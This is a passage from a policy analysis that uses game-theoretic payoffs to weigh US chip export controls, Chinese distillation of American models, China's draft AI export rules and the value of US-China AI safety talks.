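Controls that apply whatever China does make it worse off without giving it a reason to show restraint. If Washington would lift the controls in return for restraint, China would need only half as much trust to choose it. At c = 1, China's payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, but conditional controls that cut its chances by more than 17.5 points would turn its side of the game into a stag hunt.

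The exchange could also suit the United States. Its payoff is 4.2 with controls in place and both countries racing, and would rise to 6 if it lifted the controls and both countries showed restraint.

The actual controls look more like the middle row. Washington has not offered to lift them if China slows its frontier laboratories, and Beijing has not proposed a slowdown that would earn such an offer. American officials reasonably worry that China could hold back only until it had enough chips and then race, since the United States can reimpose a tariff but cannot take back chips already sold. Selling in small batches, each after an inspection, would reduce that risk. So would renting out computing power instead of selling the chips, because the owner can cut off a customer. On that view, the November curbs on remote access removed an option that might have been useful in bargaining.

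Beijing could also read any controls as evidence that the United States intends to race. If controls lowered Chinese trust from 80 to 50 percent, unconditional ones would push China from restraint into racing at c = 3, while conditional ones would not. The leverage is also unlikely to last. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own chips, but every order that goes to Huawei instead of Nvidia shortens the time until lifting the controls would be worth little to China.

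Controls give the United States more room to slow down, which no dialogue has done. The same 15 points that hurt China would raise the American payoff for restraining alone from 0.6 to 1.8, making a one-sided pause less dangerous. But they would raise the American payoff in a mutual race by just as much, so racing would remain at least as attractive as a one-sided pause, and the United States would still need 80 percent trust in China.

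### Copying, and China's own controls

A second dispute concerns distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models, and the practice is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. On September 8, about two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing so on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

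In talks that July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one reason among several.

If the American official is right, slowing down carries less risk for the United States than the accusation seems to imply, because a follower that advances mainly by copying slows down when the leader stops, as in Gan's model. If the Chinese developers are right, their progress would continue during an American pause, and the pause would need matching Chinese restraint. S therefore depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on copying, and better evidence on this would help Washington decide how much it could safely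 slow down.

Distillation would be difficult to ban by agreement. A company can notice an unusual number of questions from a group of accounts but may not be able to tell who is behind them, and a government can deny involvement, as Beijing did over commercial hacking. Each American laboratory can act against distillation alone by watching its accounts and limiting what its models reveal. Keeping the strongest models private would stop most of this copying, but it would also make the frontier even harder for China to observe.

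China has begun to build its own export controls. On October 16, its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. Technology already public would be exempt, and the ministry said most AI would remain freely exportable.

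The draft would not slow Chinese laboratories at home. Like the rare-earth rules of 2025, it gives Beijing something to suspend in a future bargain. A new export control can therefore be a hostile act or a preparation for negotiating, and the other side will find it hard to tell which.

### For and against official talks

The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, has argued for "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer under its own rules, and their experts would compare methods where both could benefit. This approach is attractive because it needs hardly any trust. A Chinese laboratory that tests its model for dangerous abilities protects people in China whether or not an American one does.

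Parallel safety work is limited to what each country would do for its own sake, which in a prisoner's dilemma does not include slowing down. It could ease the race or intensify it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety makes it easier for rivals to pace themselves, but in the RAND model, making the race less dangerous makes it more tempting. Even if the race did intensify, the work would be worth doing if it made accidents much rarer, since a safer race may be the best available result.

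Former officials who favour talks often defend them as a way to learn which risks the other government takes seriously, which of its ministries is in charge and which proposals it refuses to discuss.

Suppose Washington is 50 percent sure of Chinese restraint, and that talks could reveal for certain what China will do.

| c | Best American payoff without talks | With perfect information | Value of the information |
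|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

At c = 1 the information has no value for this decision, because the United States would race either way, but at c = 6 it is worth a good deal. These figures are upper limits on what Washington would gain by learning about China, since no real talks could reveal so much. They leave out what China would learn about the United States, which could be worth more if both governments are racing only from fear.

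Critics worry about what the talks might give away. A description of how a laboratory tests for dangerous abilities can reveal which abilities its models have, and an exchange of methods helps the follower more if the leader's methods are better. At c = 3, a loss of more than 0.3 from a leak would outweigh anything the United States could learn. This is a good reason to be selective: methods for detecting whether a model behaves differently during a test seem fairly safe to share, while details of how to make a model better at hacking do not. If the accusations about distillation are true, Chinese companies learn far more from using American products than Chinese officials could learn from the talks.

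Another objection is that China could use talks to buy time while Washington holds back controls to keep them going. The record partly supports this. The United States suspended its ownership rule for more than a year, but it did so to end the pressure over rare earths, before the AI dialogue existed. It still imposed new chip restrictions three days before Shenzhen. So far, talking about AI has not protected China's access to computing power.

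That disappointment may become a problem for the dialogue. After the Washington summit, Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Chinese officials have so far kept meeting their American counterparts despite the controls. But in 2024 they broke off arms control talks over an issue less closely connected to arms control than the controls are to AI. They could break off the AI dialogue too if the truce ends in January without a replacement.
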